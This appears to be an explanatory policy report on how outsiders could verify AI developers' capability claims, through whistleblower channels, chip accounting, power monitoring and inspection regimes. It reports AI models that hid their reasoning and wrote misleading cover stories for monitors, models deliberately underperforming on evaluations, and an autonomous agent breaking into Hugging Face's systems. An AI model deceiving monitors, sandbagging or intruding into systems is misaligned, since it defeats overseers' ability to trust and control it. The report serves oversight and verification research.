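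Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements with some departing staff, and has said it won't enforce them against anyone who raises safety concerns.

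OpenAI (2024) published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 that made staff responsible for reporting suspected misconduct. A revised version, announced in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns, so staff can raise one without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. It also covers retaliation, confidentiality and reporting outside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. The group had earlier given OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version.

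Other companies have disclosed less. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but did not publish them, and the Chinese company Z.ai skipped the questions. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, which describes internal reports of such breaches as legally protected. AIWI was not sure of the legal basis for that statement, or how far the policy covered research partners and other non-employees. It noted that four of the six major AI companies still published no whistleblowing policy.

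According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Alibaba's code of ethics promises no retaliation against employees who report breaches of law or company rules to a compliance officer. OpenAI's policy seems the best fit for an employee worried about a powerful but lawful model. At Anthropic, that employee might have to argue that the company had broken its own safety framework, and at Alibaba, that someone had broken a company rule.

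California now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. However, the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who made a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

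Even a good policy may not convince staff that reporting is safe. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and her colleagues may become more cautious either way.

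### What two dozen sources told Axios

In an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, more than two dozen anonymous sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

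An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. As Mills reports the replies, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models.

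The article is good evidence that serious worry exists at both companies. A reporter would be unlikely to misunderstand more than two dozen people about that, and the companies' replies are consistent with it. But the article can't show how common the worry is among the two companies' thousands of employees, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist.

The article is much weaker evidence of capability. It gives no test scores, so readers can't tell whether "far more powerful" means five points on a benchmark index or fifty. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the debates, which doesn't mean they tested the models, and some of those quoted on the debate over training worked outside the companies. Several sources may also have been repeating the same internal presentation, in which case they count as little more than one source.

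Ten days later, Kaplan's figures confirmed part of the claim by showing that Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one. But they provide no evidence about whether anyone can control the model. To check that, an evaluator would need the records of the containment tests, including how strong the barriers were and how often the model got past them.

The sources' anonymity is not a sign that they were exaggerating, because even someone who gave Mills an accurate test score could have lost their job for it. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency, and the proposed federal act does not list journalists among the recipients it covers. A vague description was less likely to identify a source than a test score, so these rules leave the public with the claims that are hardest to check.

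### False alarms, trade secrets and theft

Employees can be sincerely wrong, as some of Anthropic's staff were about Mythos Preview's research contributions. Mistaken reports could easily outnumber correct ones. If each year one employee in 500 misreads a result badly enough to report it, a company of 5,000 people will produce ten false alarms. If 50 people know about a lie and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there will be one correct report on average. Ten of the eleven reports would then be mistaken, but a regulator that ignored them all would miss the lie.

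Reports can also expose trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that doesn't break the law doesn't clearly have that immunity, which gives them another reason to stay quiet. SB 53 reduces the harm to companies by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General can share the reports with the legislature or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security.

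Theft is a more serious concern, because a whistleblower could do real damage by copying a model's weights or the details of an unrepaired software flaw. Whistleblowers usually don't need to copy either, because they can tell investigators the model, the date, the test and where the company keeps the results, and investigators can then demand the files. A collection of such reports would still attract spies, so the office that holds it needs security strong enough to keep them out.

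### What a receiving body needs

Suppose a company said publicly in April that none of its models could break into any of 20 test networks, and an employee tells California's Attorney General that an internal model broke into 18 of them in March. The employee's report is specific enough to check, unlike a claim such as "our models are terrifying."

The Attorney General's staff would first need to ask the employee questions, such as whether the model worked without human help and whether the networks had their normal defences. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox through which people can answer such questions and send documents anonymously. California has a hotline, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's external channels don't have to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality.

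Next, the office would need the company's records. If it asked only for the March test, the company could quickly work out who had reported it, especially if only ten people knew the result. Asking for every cybersecurity test of every internal model from January to April would protect the employee better and might reveal other results the company had left out. The office should also order the company to preserve the model's saved versions before anyone can delete them.

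Finally, someone has to repeat the test. The state could hire an evaluator to run the same version of the model, with the same tools and computing time, on the original networks and some new ones. If the model broke into 16 of the 20 original networks, the report would be broadly right. If it broke into only one, the employee might have misread the result, or the company might have supplied a different version. Interviews with other staff who saw the test could help establish which happened.

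California is poorly equipped for most of this. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialist expertise. In this example, the Attorney General could at least sue over the false statement. If the company had said nothing in April, the Attorney General would have had no clear mandate to intervene, even if the employee's report was lawful and correct. The European Commission can demand documents and test the model, but only to enforce the AI Act.

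The public may never learn the result of such an investigation. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on what employees have disclosed. The report may show how many people came forward but not which company made the false statement.

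## How could a developer show that it holds nothing stronger?

A specific report from one employee can refute an upper-bound claim, but the claim isn't established even if a hundred employees have seen nothing wrong. Suppose a developer states on 1 June that none of its models can score above 80 on a demanding cybersecurity test. Four premises have to hold: the evaluator has a complete list of the models, the testers brought out each model's full ability, no model has improved since, and no untested combination of models and tools does better. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that all four are.

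*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the checks outsiders would have to make. They would need all of these checks to confirm what a developer did not do with its chips, but only some to confirm what it did. One of the paper's hypothetical rules would have developers share their best models internationally, which would require evidence that the shared model outperforms the developer's others.

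### How each premise can fail

A developer first has to decide what counts as a model. Training produces many saved versions, and engineers can fine-tune any of them, so a full list might run to thousands of files. A workable list could include every version above a set amount of training compute, and any models fine-tuned from it. It should include retired models too, because outsiders can't confirm that a developer has deleted one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

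A listed model may score below its true ability because of weak elicitation or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models as well, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging, but an evaluator setting an upper bound can use the higher score either way. A more serious limitation is that this training requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a task that no person has yet managed.

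Even an accurate audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn. Suppose the developer's best model is 2 points below a stated limit on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If its models improve by 14 points a year, a new one will reach the limit in 52 days, or in 26 days at twice that rate. A published commitment to the tested model's weights doesn't cover the next model the developer trains.

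Nobody can test every combination either. Ten models form 45 pairs, and twenty optional tools form about a million different sets, so there are about 47 million ways to equip a pair of models. Testers can try only the few hundred most promising combinations, then add a margin in case an untested one scores higher. If the best combination they find scores 70, a claim of "at most 80" is less informative than "at most 71" but much more likely to be true.

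Any of the four premises can be false because of an honest mistake, but a developer that wants to deceive outsiders will exploit the one they check least well. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. If evaluators would notice 90% of rigged tests but only 20% of missing models, a company that wants to hide what a model can do will leave it off the list of models it gives them, and improving the tests won't prevent that.

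### Counting chips instead of models

Outsiders can't search the world for a file, but they can try to count the chips a developer would need to train a stronger model. This kind of accounting has four steps:

1. The developer declares every AI chip it owns or rents, and where each one is.
2. It declares what the chips did over a set period, such as training, experiments, serving customers and work for staff.
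3. Inspectors check these declarations, for example with power meters and by repeating samples of the declared work.
4. They add up the computing time that remains unexplained and ask whether it could have trained or run a stronger model.

Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and can account for 97% of their work over 90 days. The other 3% is equivalent to 15,000 chips working throughout. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is below California's threshold, but nearly 30 times what Magic used to train a model that predicted text better than any public open-weight one. Even if the developer accounted for 99.9%, the remainder would be about enough for one such run. Few measurements are that accurate. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the accuracy of the best grid meters at 0.1%,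 and a chip's power use is only a rough guide to how much computing it does.

Rented chips make the first step harder. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because rental deals are sometimes secret. Cloud providers would have to confirm what they rent to the developer, and the developer's partners and subsidiaries would have to declare their chips too.

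Accounting also works much better for training than for use. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a developer trained a stronger model before the accounts began, inspectors would have to find the few chips running it among half a million. The accounts therefore have to start before the training runs that matter, or inspectors must reconstruct the earlier months from old job records and electricity bills.

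### Why better algorithms make small gaps matter

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a stronger model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP left unexplained in the example is not enough. It would be enough in about eight months if the yearly factor is 3, and in about ten weeks if it is 60, so inspectors would have to keep improving their accuracy to support the same claim.

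*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how computing sites of different sizes look from outside. The table combines its descriptions with the low estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Hidden chips | What an outside observer could see | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach the same ability after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9 years |
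| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 1 month | 3 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody tries to hide them. Their evidence is one image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. If the owner conceals the site, satellites can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer could also split a training run across several small data centres.

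Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but would still leave about a million unexplained. Some of those were probably smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025.

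The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips missing, and an organisation that controlled all of them could do 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. They would more likely be scattered among many owners, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how covert projects would work.

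### What nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with unexplained remainders for decades, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit routinely to compare the records with their own measurements. They call the difference "material unaccounted for" and judge it against 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount a state might need for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the figures can't rule out a loss of 80 kg. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras, which can reveal tampering even when the totals look right.

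Routine visits can confirm a declaration without showing that it is complete. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a complex they had visited for years to check declared material. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places.

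The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the other member has no right to refuse. But no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

A regulator could combine routine visits to a developer's data centres with a right to demand the full job records for any day. If a hidden training run lasted 90 days of a year, inspectors who checked five random days at the right data centre would have a 76% chance of picking at least one day of the run. They would still have to recognise the run, which the developer might have labelled as routine experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation,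 as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

The comparison with weapons fails mainly because a model is a file. Unlike plutonium, it can be copied, and the computing power needed to train an equally capable one falls by a factor of three every year. AI research is also harder to detect than uranium enrichment, which leaves particles that inspectors can wipe off a surface and analyse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

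AI inspectors would have some advantages, though. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. New chips are therefore much easier to track than those already sold. A government can also use its courts to compel a domestic developer to open its records, which it can't do to a foreign state.

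### Signs the developer does not control

Electricity companies could find some undeclared chips without the developer's help. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes. This steady load would stand out if it had its own meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used data from its meters and power lines to locate illegal cannabis farms, and cut electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that these farms used about as much power as the 16 chips and their cooling would.

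Chips that share an electricity meter with a larger business would be harder to find. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, and Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take roughly as many visits as US workplace-safety inspectors now make, about 30,000 a year. Electricity use would be even less helpful for detecting a secret project at a known developer, which could use a data centre that already draws hundreds of megawatts. Parshall cites research showing that training and inference have different patterns of power use. These patterns could reveal that a cluster was training a model, but not how capable the model was.

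Hiring has a similar weakness as evidence. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them for a secret programme. But a frontier developer already employs such people and can move them to a new project without outward sign. If AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

A security incident can reveal a model that nobody outside the company was looking for. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6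 Sol. OpenAI called the unreleased model a "pre-release model", but said a week later that it was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

A list of models awaiting release would have omitted that prototype. The intrusion left evidence on another company's servers, but outsiders still needed OpenAI to identify the model. Such incidents are also too rare for their absence to be good evidence that a developer has no hidden model. If 5% of hidden models caused an incident each year, someone who saw a 20% chance that a developer had one should lower that only to about 19% after a year without an incident.

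### Adding up the checks

Several imperfect checks can together provide good evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a stronger model. Three independent checks would each find such a model half the time, and none ever raises a false alarm. If all three find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.5³) / (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8) = 0.025 / 0.825 ≈ 3%.

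If the three checks instead share one blind spot, so that they always succeed or fail together, they amount to a single check. The probability then falls only to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of hidden models can't be found by any of the three checks, but each check still finds half of all hidden models. Three clean results then leave about a 7% probability that the developer has a hidden model. Even a hundred more checks with the same blind spot would barely lower that probability, but one new check that found half of the models in the blind spot would reduce it to 4%.

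Many of the checks share blind spots. Capability tests and risk reports usually start from the developer's own list of models, so both can miss a model that isn't on it. Satellites and utility records both miss a secret run inside a declared data centre. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can both fail if only a few loyal people know about the run. A regulator would therefore learn more from one check of each kind than from three of the same kind.

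Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of checks. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. States could start using them soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. A determined cheat could probably get around the hardware checks until engineers have developed them much further.

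### What agreements to slow down would need

Governments that agree to slow or pause AI development need upper-bound claims, because each must believe that the others are not secretly training something stronger. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), both sides would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

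Each side could accept some uncertainty about whether the other was complying, as long as it would probably discover a secret advance in time to respond. In Gan's model, this gets harder as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to just under six months two years later. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, they would have a 72% chance of finding it within 12 months but only a 47% chance within six. To keep the chance at 72%, they would need a monthly chance of 19%.

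Better monitoring costs more, and in Gan's example the cost becomes too high to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to 32 months, still far short of Plan A's five years, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures are illustrative and depend on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI found in October that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, and an agreement that capped chip production could slow the growth further.

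Limits on chips would not stop algorithms from improving. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for a pause to last more than a few months. Inspectors would then have to establish that nobody was doing the prohibited research, which requires fewer chips than a large training run and is harder to detect.

Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett sees some precedent for overcoming this in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If a site stayed closed, the other side would have to use its size and power supply to estimate how many chips it could hold, and count them all as unexplained.
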